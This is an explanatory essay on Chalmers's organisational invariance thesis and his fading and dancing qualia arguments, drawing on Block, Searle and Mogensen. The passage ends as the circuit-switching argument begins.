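# Does fine-grained functional organisation determine what experience is like?

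## What the thesis says

Organisational invariance is the thesis that two systems with the same detailed pattern of internal cause and effect have the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. The thesis implies that if silicon chips, or people with radios, were arranged to reproduce the pattern in a human brain closely enough, the system would see red and suffer headaches just as the human does. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the thesis under that name in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) and argued for it with thought experiments about replacing neurons. He returned to the argument in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

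The thesis is about what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as the look of red or the feel of a headache. Philosophers call this phenomenal character, or qualia. A person who sees a ripe tomato can pick it out from the leaves, name its colour and remember it the next day. The red also looks a certain way to her, and this look is part of what her experience is like.

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that phenomenal character depends somehow on physical facts, since a general anaesthetic stops experience. Chalmers distinguishes the strength of this dependence from its shape. Strength concerns whether the physical facts necessitate experience or produce it only through a law that could have been different, as the law of gravity could have been. Shape concerns which physical properties experience depends on. The many candidates include the brain's mass, temperature, chemistry,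 quantum states, and the pattern in which the activity of some cells raises or lowers the activity of others. Some theorists favour the biochemistry and some the quantum states, but Chalmers favours the pattern. On his view, chemistry matters only indirectly, by maintaining that pattern.

### Parts, states and rules

On Chalmers's definition, specifying a functional organisation means stating how many parts there are, how many states each part can be in, and the rules by which the parts' states and any inputs bring about later states and outputs. This leaves open what the parts are and what their states consist in.

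For example, a system could have two parts, A and B, that can each be in state 0 or 1, and an input that is also 0 or 1. At each time step, A takes the state that B had, and B takes the value "A XOR input", which is 1 when A and the input differ and 0 when they agree. The output is A's state. The table shows every case.

| A, B now | A, B next if input is 0 | A, B next if input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
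| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

If both parts start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 1, the pair moves to 0,1, then 1,0, then 0,1, then 1,1. The successive outputs are 0, 1, 0, 1.

An electrician could build this from two relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. An open relay stands for 0 and a closed one for 1, and a clock sends a pulse every second. At each pulse, relay A takes the state that relay B had just before the pulse. Relay B closes if exactly one of relay A and a separate input switch was closed just before the pulse, and otherwise opens. A lamp shines while relay A is closed.

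Two people could do the same job. Ann and Ben each hold up a card, white for 0 or black for 1. A referee shows a white or black card as the input and blows a whistle. At the whistle, Ann switches to the colour Ben was showing. Ben switches to the colour Ann was showing if the referee's card is white, and to the opposite colour if it is black. A spectator reads the output off Ann's card.

A physical system realises a functional organisation when it divides into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, and the causal dependencies among them match the rules. The relays and the people both realise the organisation in the table. They share all eight entries, including those that a particular run never uses. If the referee had shown white at the first whistle, Ben's card would have stayed white, just as relay B would have stayed open if the input switch had been open at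 the first pulse. Two actors who had only rehearsed the sequence of colours could show the same colours for four whistles, but they would not realise the organisation, because their cards would not depend on one another in this way.

The two systems are otherwise very different. The relays weigh a few grams, draw current and could run hundreds of times faster. Ann and Ben breathe, get bored and know that they are playing a game. None of this appears in the table, and if the thesis is true, none of it bears directly on whether a system with this organisation has experience, or on what kind. Ann and Ben each have experiences of their own, but the question is about the system they make up together. The thesis doesn't imply that either toy system has any experience, because it applies only when one starts from a conscious system, and nobody has offered a reason to think that two relays are conscious.

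### Grain, and what counts as a duplicate

The same lump of matter has many functional organisations, because one can divide it into parts and states more or less finely. How finely one does so is the grain of the description. Relay A contains a coil, a spring and a pair of contacts, while Ann contains billions of neurons, so at that grain the two have almost nothing in common. A description can also be too coarse. If it leaves out B, "A is at 0" no longer determines the output, since A at 0 can be followed by either a 0 or a 1.

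Chalmers therefore requires a grain fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, meaning what it would do in any circumstances it might meet. A description of the brain as two hemispheres that affect each other, with a handful of states each, is far too coarse. He uses individual neurons for illustration and thinks that level is probably fine enough, though a coarser one might be too. If a duplicate had to match a brain molecule by molecule, only another brain would qualify, and few people would dispute that two physically identical brains have matching experiences. Requiring a match only at a coarser grain allows more varied duplicates and makes the thesis bolder.

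It also matters that the definition allows many parts. Two decades earlier, in *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) examined a theory on which each type of psychological state is a state of a single abstract machine. A "machine table" specifies such a machine by listing the output and next state for every state and input, sometimes with probabilities. They objected that a person can feel one thing and think another at the same moment, whereas a single machine is in only one state at a time. Several machines running in parallel and exchanging signals would be a better model. One can always combine them into a single equivalent machine, just as one can treat A and B as one part with four states, but the combined description no longer shows that two things were going on, whereas Chalmers's definition has separate parts from the outset.

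Two systems can share an organisation and still do different things. When the relays are at 0,1 and Ann and Ben are at 1,0, the lamp is dark and Ann's card is black, even though the same table governs both pairs. Chalmers's own example is a sleeping twin, who might share his organisation but certainly does not share his experiences. So he also requires the systems to be in corresponding states at the time in question. Systems that meet this condition and share their organisation at a fine enough grain are functional isomorphs.

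The thesis is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to those of the original. Two experiences are qualitatively identical if what it is like to have them is exactly the same, even if they are separate experiences, as when two people have the same sort of headache. The thesis implies that organisation is sufficient for a given experience, but not that it is necessary, so the thesis allows that a creature with a very different organisation might have the same sort of headache.

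### The relevant sense of "possible"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "possible", which has at least three uses here. A situation is logically possible when its description contains no contradiction. It is metaphysically possible when things really could have been that way, given what they are. Many philosophers hold that a situation can be logically possible but metaphysically impossible. "This water contains no hydrogen" is not a contradiction, but if water is H2O, there could never have been water without hydrogen. A situation is nomically possible when the actual laws of nature allow it, even if it never happens and nobody could engineer it. A ball of solid gold a kilometre across is nomically possible, although nobody is going to make one. A rocket that travels faster than light is nomically impossible, even though its description contains no contradiction.

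Organisational invariance is a claim about nomic possibility, or what the laws of nature permit. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, states it in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. If a system is conscious in a world that the laws of nature permit, then any system with the same fine-grained organisation, in that world or any other the laws permit, has matching experiences. Because this is a proposed law, only a case that could occur under the laws of nature would refute it. A coherent story about a system with the same organisation that feels nothing is not enough. Chalmers makes a comparison with relativity, since a world without relativity is intelligible but this is no evidence against Einstein.

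Mogensen points out another consequence of resting the claim on nomic possibility. Because the principle is a conditional, it is consistent with the hypothesis that only neurons, glia and the like could ever make up an isomorph of a conscious brain. If so, the principle could still be true, but it wouldn't apply to any silicon system, because none could be an isomorph.

### Nonreductive functionalism

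Functionalists hold that a mental state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is. On the usual sketch, pain is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes distress, a wish for relief and wincing. This view appealed to people partly because so many different kinds of animals seem to feel pain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts, Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s against theorists who identified each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. Their theory requires a single physical-chemical kind of state that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all have whenever they feel pain. Putnam thought it very unlikely that there is one. However, all these animals could have states with the same causal role.

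Putnam's point is weaker than organisational invariance. He allows the same kind of mental state to occur in different materials, while invariance requires the same experience wherever the fine-grained organisation is the same. Someone could agree with him about octopuses and still hold that a silicon isomorph feels nothing.

Other functionalist views make stronger claims than invariance does. Analytic functionalists hold that the word "pain" means a state with a certain causal role. Others make no claim about the word's meaning but identify pain with a functional state, roughly as chemists identified water with H2O. Block and Fodor examined a theory of this kind. Both views rule out an isomorph without experience, the first because a state that had the role but was not pain would be a contradiction, and the second because nothing could be in the functional state without being in pain. Opponents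 therefore need only show that such an isomorph is logically or metaphysically possible. As Joseph Levine explains in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), the argument requires only that it be possible for a whole nation to realise the right organisation without being in pain.

Chalmers thinks these modest arguments have the best chance of success. Absent and inverted qualia seem intelligible to him, and that may be enough to refute both views, given some further assumptions about how intelligibility bears on possibility. It would not refute his own view, nonreductive functionalism, which holds that functional organisation determines experience by natural necessity and that experience need not reduce to functional organisation.

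He does not claim more for two reasons. First, the scenarios he presents as wildly implausible in his replacement arguments still seem coherent, so they do not appear to be contradictions. Second, the arguments rely on the observation that some brains have experience. Even if someone proved by logic alone that if one system with organisation F has a certain experience, then every system with F has it, we would still need an actual case to conclude that every system with F does have it, and logic does not supply one. The conditional would also be true in a world where no brain had ever felt anything.

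This is why people who disagree about the nature of consciousness can agree on invariance. A property dualist, who holds that experience is a feature of the world beyond the physical ones, can treat invariance as a law connecting physical organisation with experience, or as a consequence of a deeper law of that kind. A physicalist, who holds that experience is nothing over and above the physical, can treat invariance as a consequence of what experience is. They still disagree about whether a world physically identical to ours could have lacked experience, but they need not disagree about which systems in this world have it. However, a physicalist who identifies pain with the activity of a particular sort of neural tissue cannot accept invariance, at least if isomorphs without that tissue can exist.

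### Absent qualia

A critic of invariance may say that an isomorph could lack experience altogether, a case known as absent qualia. The most famous illustration comes from Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, an extract from his essay "Troubles with Functionalism". Block first imagines a body that looks human from outside but has a hollow head. Inside the head, the nerves from the sense organs connect to a bank of lights, and the nerves to the muscles connect to a set of buttons. A crowd of little men watches a card on the wall that shows the current state, and each man carries out one entry of a machine table. For example, one man's only duty is to press output button 191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and input light 17 comes on. If the table describes you, the body behaves as you do.

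Block then replaces the little men with the billion people of China, who are connected to one another and to the artificial body by two-way radios. Letters displayed on satellites, visible to everyone, replace the state card. He wants a version that might be possible under the laws of nature, and he thinks it is not at all obvious that such a system is physically impossible, at least for an hour. He answers the objection that it would run too slowly by saying that speed doesn't matter, since we might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only in time-lapse films. He concludes that there is a prima facie doubt whether the system has any qualitative states.

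Its relation to Chalmers's thesis is not straightforward, because Block's citizens carry out table entries and do not stand in for neurons. The toy system above has two parts but eight entries, and each further two-state part doubles the number of joint states, so a table for anything like a mind would be absurdly large. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's reply that an adequate table would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 little men, too many for anyone to picture well enough to have intuitions about them. That is a good reply to the original version, but it does not help against a version in which each person does the work of one neuron. About a hundred billion people would then suffice, which is a hundred times Block's billion but still a crowd one can more or less imagine. *Four Challenges to Functionalism*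 discusses a system like this and concedes that it is hopelessly unrealistic, because there are too few people, they would be too slow, and they would get bored and careless. The case is still intelligible, and many readers feel strongly that such a system would not have mental states like ours.

John Searle (1980) uses water pipes in a similar way in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese and who operates a large system of pipes by following written instructions about which valves to open. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and when he has opened all the right valves, correct answers in Chinese come out. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He calls water pipes, along with stones, wind and toilet paper, "the wrong kind of stuff". His argument is about understanding, and more generally intentionality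 (the way in which thoughts are about things). Chalmers applied the example to experience. Searle denies that copying the formal structure of neural firing is enough to copy the brain's power to produce a mind, but he does not think that only neurons could produce one. He leaves open whether Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, and compares this to the question whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

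### Inverted qualia

A subtler critic grants that the isomorph has experience but doubts that it has the same kind. The idea goes back to John Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes a version in which strawberries and ripe tomatoes produce the visual experiences that grass and cucumbers actually produce, and vice versa. A person with this inversion would stop at the same traffic lights as everyone else and would still call tomatoes "red", because they too learned the word from tomatoes.

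PhilPapers' *The Inverted Spectrum* explains that an inversion of colour experience can go unnoticed only if colour experience has an axis of symmetry, about which all the colours can be flipped without changing any of the similarities and differences among them. If orange looked closer to red than to yellow before the flip and closer to yellow after it, the person's judgements of similarity would reveal the inversion. Most philosophers, though not all, accept that colour has such an axis.

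Chalmers cites Sydney Shoemaker (1982) and Terence Horgan (1984) among those who take this position. His thesis is threatened by the version in which the inverted pair are functional isomorphs. Functional organisation might then determine that a system has experience, but not whether it sees red or blue when it looks at an apple. That would have to depend on something else, perhaps a detail of neurophysiology. Shoemaker also popularised a version in which the inversion happens within one person's life. *The Inverted Spectrum* (2009), an article on the same theme, describes this version using a man called Fred, who has one colour spectrum at one time and the inverse spectrum at another. Fred's case matters because both experiences occur in one mind, so one can ask whether he would notice the change.

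### Why intuition could not settle it

In 1972, Block and Fodor pressed the inverted qualia challenge against functionalism, but noted a possible reply. A functionalist could say that inversion never occurs because, as a matter of natural law, anything that changed a state's qualitative character would also change its function. They remarked that this reply might look like "blatant apriorism", and recommended waiting for evidence. They treated absent qualia as a further difficulty. For all anyone knew, they wrote, the laws of nature might allow two functionally identical states of which only one had any qualitative content. Functionalism would then have to count an organism as in pain even though it felt nothing, which they found unacceptable. Chalmers later defended a claim of natural law against both challenges.

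No evidence has emerged for or against the thesis, and it is hard to see how any could. A functional isomorph has the same behavioural dispositions as the original by definition, so any test based on what the system says or does gives the same result whether or not it feels anything. The debate has therefore relied on intuition. Block's readers found it bizarre that a population of people could collectively feel pain. Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons do give rise to pain, which is equally bizarre.

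Block had answered this retort in 1978. We know that we have brains and that we have qualia, he wrote, so we have an overwhelming reason to set aside any doubt about brains, and we have no such reason in the case of the crowd. Its screams and winces aren't evidence of experience, because people designed it to mimic ours. This is a fair reason to trust that brains have experience, but it gives less support to the intuition that the crowd has none. Brains are the only case in which anyone can check that kind of intuition, and someone who found a brain just as strange, without knowing he had one himself, would have wrongly concluded that it had no experience.

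The opponents of functionalism also disagreed among themselves. Shoemaker thought that spectra could be inverted, but he argued in a long exchange with Block, which included Shoemaker's *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, that qualia could not be absent. Other philosophers gave up functionalism about qualia and returned to physical reduction, because they thought functional descriptions were too abstract to capture what a sensation is like.

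Block held that one should not accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence unless there is independent support for the consequence, a way to explain the absurdity away, or a good reason to believe the doctrine. Chalmers tried to supply a good reason to believe that functional organisation determines experience. He began with a conscious person rather than a system made of crowds or plumbing. He then imagined replacing the person's neurons with silicon parts that do the same job, so that the functional organisation stays the same. He did not claim this was a proof. He allowed that a critic could still believe in absent or inverted qualia, but she would then have to accept some very odd things about how much a rational person can fail to know about his own experience.

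## The argument from replacing neurons one at a time

Before Chalmers, other philosophers had imagined swapping a brain's neurons for artificial parts. They had used the idea since at least 1980, mostly to argue against Searle, and not always to make a point about experience.

Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a short commentary on Searle's paper, imagined replacing more and more of your brain cells with chips, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. You would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn wondered whether this was a fair description of what Searle believed. The passage is about meaning, not about what experience is like, and it works by making Searle's view look odd. In *The Mind's I*, an anthology that reprinted Searle's paper in 1981, the editors added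 that he had given no clear way to tell when meaning disappears from such a system. That complaint is weak by itself, since many real changes have no clear moment at which they happen.

Chalmers lists Steven Savitt among the others who had discussed neuron replacement. Savitt's 1982 commentary on Searle was about the "brain simulator" reply, which holds that a machine could understand Chinese if it simulated a whole human brain, neuron by neuron.

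In *Against Neural Chauvinism*, Cuda (1985) imagines homunculi, or little people, who know a great deal of neurophysiology and have tiny devices that can read and change the state of a neuron. They take over the work of a man's neurons until none of the originals is left. Cuda's target is physicalists like Searle, who reject functionalism because it would attribute consciousness to things like water pipes. They have to say what happens to the man's experience as the homunculi replace his neurons. Cuda says explicitly that this is not an argument for functionalism, and he does not try to answer dualists.

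In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff draws the strongest conclusion from the scenario, that reasoning alone shows that function fixes experience and that denying this is a contradiction. He imagines that a mad surgeon secretly replaces the left half of your visual cortex, which processes what you see on the right, with a gadget of wires and transistors that affects the rest of the brain exactly as the tissue did. The next day you read a page, and because everything outside the gadget works as before, you think and say that both sides of the page look the same. Zuboff finds it absurd that the right side could still look radically different. He argues that the gadget could not have swapped the colours without your noticing either, because a swap goes unnoticed only if it covers all colour experience, and your memories and the left side of the page still have their old colours. He then argues that if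 replacing one chunk of brain changes nothing, replacing the next changes nothing either, and so on until the whole brain has been replaced.

The claim about what you would think and say follows from Zuboff's description of the gadget, at least if thinking is a matter of brain activity. The claim about experience also assumes that you could have said so if the right side of the page had looked different. Someone who thinks that experience depends on neural tissue will deny this about the gadget, and she doesn't obviously contradict herself. Chalmers's claim is weaker, since it is only about what the laws of nature permit.

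### From one chip to Robot

To refute the view that absent qualia are nomically possible, Chalmers first assumes that it is true. He supposes that the isomorph without experience is made of silicon chips, and calls it Robot. Silicon is only an example, and a critic who thinks some other material would prevent experience can substitute it.

The conscious person is Chalmers, at a basketball game. Fans are shouting, the air smells of junk food, he has a throbbing headache, and the players are wearing bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot is in the same situation, takes in the same inputs and behaves similarly, but by assumption it experiences nothing.

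He then imagines a series of systems that leads from himself to Robot. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron. The chip computes digitally, but the neurons around it use electrical signals and chemical ions, so tiny transducers convert the incoming signals into digital form. The chip computes what the neuron would have done, and the transducers convert the result back into electrical and chemical signals. As long as the chip's outputs depend on its inputs in the way the neuron's did, the functional organisation of the whole brain is unchanged.

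In the second system, a chip replaces a neighbouring neuron as well. The two chips don't need to communicate chemically, so a digital connection replaces the converters between them. Later systems contain larger and larger blocks of silicon, with converters only at the edges, where silicon meets living tissue. If glia, the brain's other main cells, contribute to the processing, chips replace them too. In the last system, no biochemical process plays an essential role. Every system in the series receives signals from a body and moves that body.

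Replacing the brain's hundred billion neurons one at a time would take a hundred billion steps, each affecting a billionth of one per cent of the neurons. Every system in the series is a functional isomorph of the original, so each would cheer at the same baskets and complain about the same headache. The original has rich experience and Robot has none, which raises the question of what it is like to be one of the systems in between.

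Chalmers considers a system about halfway along, whose experience has degraded a great deal but not disappeared, and calls it Joe. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees a faded pink. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels a headache as only a mild twinge. He has also lost many of the distinctions between shades, because if they all survived until the last moment and then vanished together, that would be another kind of sudden loss. Yet Joe exclaims about the vivid uniforms and, when asked, claims to see many subtly different reds.

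The order in which the surgeons replace Joe's neurons with chips could affect what his experience is like. Mogensen considers a version in which they begin with all and only the neurons that encode visual information. One might then expect Joe to be blind but still hear the crowd perfectly well, even though he would go on praising the uniforms.

### The premises

The argument can be set out as follows.

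1. Suppose that absent qualia are nomically possible, so that a conscious person could have an isomorph, Robot, with no experience.
2. Then there could be a series of systems from the person to Robot, in which each is a functional isomorph of the person and differs only slightly from the one before.
3. Somewhere along this series, experience either stops suddenly or fades away.
4. If it stops suddenly, the laws of nature contain a brute discontinuity, which is implausible.
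5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it experiences, which is also implausible.
6. So absent qualia are probably not nomically possible, and Robot is conscious after all.

The argument depends on Premise 2, which requires more than the existence of Robot, because the laws of nature might allow a complete silicon brain even if no chip could work among living neurons. Premise 3 is meant to cover every option, but Mogensen argues that it could instead become indeterminate whether the system has any experience. Premise 4 rules out vivid experience ending at a single replacement. Chalmers argues that any particular point, such as 50 per cent neural or 25 per cent, would be arbitrary. One could also replace the crucial neuron a few molecules at a time, and then one of these tiny replacements would end the whole experience of the basketball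 game.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5, because most people who reject organisational invariance would rather say that experience fades than that it vanishes suddenly. The premise is about Joe, not Robot. Robot also says, wrongly, that the uniforms are vivid, but Chalmers doesn't find this especially troubling, since there is in a sense no subject to be mistaken. A critic who believes in absent qualia has already accepted a system like Robot, but she has not yet accepted a conscious subject who is thinking clearly, paying attention and not malfunctioning, yet cannot tell a twinge from a throbbing headache. The series is meant to show that if she accepts Robot, she has to accept Joe too.

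Joe is wrong in what he judges as well as in what he says. On a functional account of judgement, to judge that the uniforms are vivid is to be in a state that causes you to say so, remember it later and draw conclusions from it. Joe is in the same state as Chalmers by this standard, so he sincerely judges that his experience is vivid. Chalmers regards it as one of the most salient empirical facts about conscious beings that those with the necessary concepts can at least form reasonable judgements about their experiences. He doesn't claim that anyone is infallible, and critics dispute whether the generalisation extends to someone in Joe's position.

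Experience fades every night as people fall asleep, and it would presumably also fade as one went back through our ancestors to something like a trilobite. A dog's experience of colour is poorer than ours. These cases raise no such puzzle, because functioning changes along with experience. Someone who is drowsy doesn't believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences, unless he has started to dream, in which case he may well be having them. A dog's visual system is worse than ours at telling colours apart. But Joe's visual system discriminates wavelengths as finely as Chalmers's does, and he thinks his experience reflects those discriminations. Falling asleep is therefore no counterexample to premise 5, which only concerns fading while functional organisation stays the same.

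These everyday cases are weaker as positive support for the premise. They show experience and functioning declining together in brains made of neurons from start to finish. The dispute is about cases in which the material changes but the functioning doesn't, and nobody has seen one.

Chalmers presents all this as a plausibility argument. He compares it with Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which quantum mechanics seems to leave a cat neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. The thought experiment didn't establish any one interpretation of quantum mechanics, but every interpretation has to account for the cat, and some do so more easily than others. Similarly, every theory of consciousness has to account for Joe.

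Suppose a critic accepts the first three premises, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the laws permit sudden loss and a 10 per cent chance that they permit a subject like Joe. She then can't give absent qualia more than a 15 per cent chance, because absent qualia would require one or the other. Someone who accepts the same three premises but is 60 per cent confident that a silicon isomorph could feel nothing must be at least 60 per cent confident that the laws permit either sudden loss or a subject like Joe. The argument limits which opinions each of them can consistently hold together, but it doesn't settle which opinion to revise. Chalmers thinks we have better reason to trust the generalisation about self-knowledge than any hunch about silicon.

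Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has experience of some kind. Robot could see blue where Chalmers sees red, and the systems in between could see intermediate colours just as vividly and with as many distinctions. None of them would be wrong in the way Joe is. Chalmers has a separate argument against that possibility, which he originally considered the stronger of the two. Mogensen reports that Chalmers now considers the argument about fading stronger.

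### Searle's patient

Searle described a different outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in a passage that Chalmers quotes at length. As the chips go in, the patient finds that his conscious experience is shrinking while his behaviour stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, he wants to cry out that he is going totally blind, but he hears his own voice say, out of his control, that he sees a red object. His experience eventually shrinks to nothing without any observer noticing.

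This horrible story would let Searle avoid premise 5, because the patient is not mistaken about his experience. He knows exactly what is happening to him, but his knowledge has no effect on what he says or does. Searle also considered that the chips might slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers sets that case aside because a paralysed patient no longer has the original functional organisation, so the thesis does not apply to him.

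Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could support the patient's new beliefs. Each remaining neuron receives the same signals as it would have without the operation, and fires exactly when it would have fired. Together, these neurons are a subset of those that supported the patient's usual beliefs, so nothing in them corresponds to his amazement or his desire to cry out. The chips only do what the missing neurons would have done, and Searle would deny that the silicon is having the new thoughts. The new beliefs would then have to come from some interaction between neurons and silicon that produces horror in the patient but makes no difference to the processing anywhere. Chalmers might just about believe that a change of material could turn a few experiences from red to blue, but he finds it much harder to believe that it could turn the thought that this is a nice basketball game into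 the thought that one is trapped in a horror film.

The reply assumes that a person's beliefs cannot change unless some process in him changes too. Chalmers says that only a very strong sort of dualist would deny this. A property dualist, whose dualism is only about experience, can accept the reply because she can still think that believing something consists in what the brain does.

A dualist can resist the argument if she thinks that believing goes on in a non-physical mind. If this mind acts on the brain, then the patient's horror ought to change how some of his neurons fire, and he would no longer be a functional isomorph. So his new beliefs must have no effect on his brain. Chalmers complains that the rules connecting beliefs to brains would then be arbitrary, with the same organisation producing delight in neurons and despair in silicon. This seems a little unfair to the dualist, who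 can say that the patient's mind notices its visual experience shrinking and draws the obvious conclusion, which is not an arbitrary rule. Her real difficulty is that the mind has to do so much without any help from the brain. To be amazed, the patient has to understand the doctors' question, remember how red things used to look and compare that with how they look now. Strokes and alcohol interfere with all of these abilities, which is hard to explain if they don't depend on the brain.

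A critic could also resist the reply without being a dualist, by holding that the content of a belief depends on what the believer is made of. Searle lent this view some support in his 1980 paper, where he called intentionality a biological phenomenon, as likely to depend on its particular biochemistry as lactation or photosynthesis. If he is right, two systems could go through the same processes and still believe different things. The patient's unchanged processing would then not show that his beliefs are unchanged, unless Chalmers assumes the link between processing and belief that this critic denies.

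But she still has to explain why silicon would give the patient this particular belief. If silicon cannot support meaning, the natural result is the one Pylyshyn described, in which a person keeps talking but gradually stops meaning anything. The patient would then lose beliefs rather than acquire the accurate and rather complicated belief that he is going blind while his voice denies it.

Losing beliefs might help the critic in another way, since a system with no beliefs can't be mistaken, whatever it says about red uniforms. Whether this works depends on the order of replacement. If vision and belief depend on different parts of the brain, as is at least roughly true, the surgeons could replace only the visual areas. The tissue that supports Joe's beliefs would keep its original biochemistry and fire as before, so there would be no reason to think that his beliefs had lost their content.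 He would still believe that he was seeing bright red. To avoid this, the critic has to say that what Joe believes depends on what his visual areas are made of, even though that makes no difference to the tissue that supports his beliefs. This view is possible, but much stranger than the view that meaning is biological.

### Crowds and clerks

Chalmers thinks the same reasoning applies to isomorphs of any shape, size and material, as long as a suitable series leads to them. He imagines tiny homunculi replacing the neurons one at a time, much as in Cuda's story. If they wouldn't fit, people of normal size could do the work from outside the body, connected to it by radio. The series ends with the version of Block's crowd in which each person does the job of one neuron. If the crowd has no experience, then either experience disappears suddenly somewhere in the series, or the series includes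 a half-human, half-crowd version of Joe.

A second series starts from the crowd. One person takes over a colleague's job as well as their own and keeps a written record of the state of each neuron they stand in for. Others do the same until a single clerk does every job. To update a neuron, the clerk looks up the records of the neurons that feed into it, works out its next state from the rules, and writes that down. The result resembles Searle's Chinese room, the version of his water-pipe story in which the man works with symbols on paper. Chalmers accepts that if the causal organisation is still there, even in a system of marks on paper, the system has experiences like the original's.

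Chalmers doesn't mean that the clerk has them, since the clerk merely helps the causal process along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his later description of the room as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space". The clerk could have a clear head while the system had a headache, so asking him how he felt would tell you nothing about how the system felt.

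Unlike the chips, the clerk would be too slow. At one record a second, he would need about 3,200 years to update a hundred billion neurons once. Block's remark that a mind could run very slowly doesn't remove the problem, because the argument needs every system in the series to share the original's behavioural dispositions, and a body that took millennia to react wouldn't share them. Living neurons also need their inputs on time, which a slow crowd of homunculi couldn't provide. So the homunculi and the clerk have to be impossibly fast, or the rest of the brain, the body and the basketball game have to slow down to match. It is a separate question whether marks on paper that one clerk updates in turn have the same causal organisation as neurons that act on one another directly.

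The Stanford Encyclopedia article reports opposing views on whether such a crowd could understand Chinese. Jack Copeland pointed out that if no individual in the crowd understands Chinese, it doesn't follow that the simulation as a whole doesn't. Roger Penrose imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and found it very implausible that their activity could produce an understanding that did not affect their own consciousness in any way. Copeland is right about the logic, but that leaves open whether the crowd understands anything. Penrose relies on the sort of intuition that the replacement argument was meant to make unnecessary.

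The series does give Chalmers a reply to people who share Penrose's intuition. When you picture the crowd by itself, you see only a lot of people with radios. But if the series starts with a man who has a headache and ends with the crowd, anyone who denies that the crowd has a headache must say when the pain began to ease and why the man kept asking for an aspirin.

But the crowd and the clerk add no new evidence for the premises. The conclusions about silicon, crowds and notebooks all depend on the same claim about what a rational subject can know of his own experience, so a reason to doubt that claim is a reason to doubt all three. The extension mainly makes the conclusion harder to believe, which can count against the argument. Someone who is more confident that a pile of notebooks can't have a headache than that Joe can't be wrong about his should reject premise 5. If she is confident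 only because the notebooks seem odd, her reason is weak, because brains are odd too. Premise 5 at least generalises from something people observe in themselves, although everyone who has observed it so far has had a brain made of neurons.

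## The argument from switching between two circuits

Gradual replacement counts against the possibility of absent qualia because someone like Joe would be badly wrong about his own experience. It counts much less against inverted qualia, since the subjects between a person who sees red and an isomorph who sees blue could see intermediate colours without losing any vividness or any distinctions. They would use the word "red" for a colour that the original person would call something else, but anyone who believes in inverted qualia already accepts this of the isomorph. Chalmers regards the intermediate subjects as milder cases of inversion, no more problematic than the extreme one.

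It is hard to say what colours the intermediate subjects would see. Take an inversion that swaps red and green and leaves the other colours alone. If red and green moved towards each other, tomatoes and grass would look the same colour halfway along, and a subject who claimed that they looked different would be wrong about his experience, much as Joe is. Chalmers suggests in *The Conscious Mind* that the intermediate subjects might see entirely new colours, which ordinary people can't experience. This would solve the problem by providing an extra dimension, which a set of colours needs to turn over without losing any distinctions. Similarly, you can't turn a paper outline of a left hand into that of a right hand by sliding it across a table, but you can by lifting it and turning it over. Chalmers finds the idea of new colours odd but not vastly implausible, so he looks for another argument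 against inversion.

Some people may already have inverted colour experiences. Chalmers cites the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, who discussed two genetic abnormalities of the retina. One makes the cells that normally respond in the "red" pattern respond in the "green" pattern, and the other does the reverse. Either abnormality alone causes red-green colour blindness. Someone who inherited both would sort colours much as other people do, but might see red where they see green. This case doesn't count against organisational invariance, because light affects the cells in this person's visual system differently, so he isn't a functional isomorph of someone with normal vision. A person whose nerves from the eye were crossed at birth wouldn't be one either.

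### Finding two neighbours in the series

Chalmers begins with the same series of replacements, but he looks only at the systems in which surgeons have replaced 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the brain. He argues that at least one pair of neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, meaning that a single person who had both experiences could tell them apart.

Some differences in experience are too small to notice. Nobody can see a tiny change in a shade of red, but at least some such changes must alter the experience. Otherwise a thousand of them could lead from red to blue without any change in experience, which is absurd. The question is how large a difference in experience ten such undetectable changes could add up to.

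Suppose, for illustration, that red and blue are 40 just-noticeable steps apart, where one step is the smallest difference the person can detect. If each of the ten intervals covered fewer than four steps, together they would cover fewer than 40, and the series would never reach blue. At least one interval must therefore cover four steps or more, which the person could easily notice. This holds even if the colours jump about or double back on the way, because a detour only adds to the distance the ten intervals have to cover.

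### Flipping the switch

Chalmers supposes that he is at one end of such an interval and sees red, while someone called Bill is at the other end and sees blue. A smaller difference in experience would do, as long as it was noticeable. The only physical difference between them is that Bill has silicon chips in one small region where Chalmers has neurons.

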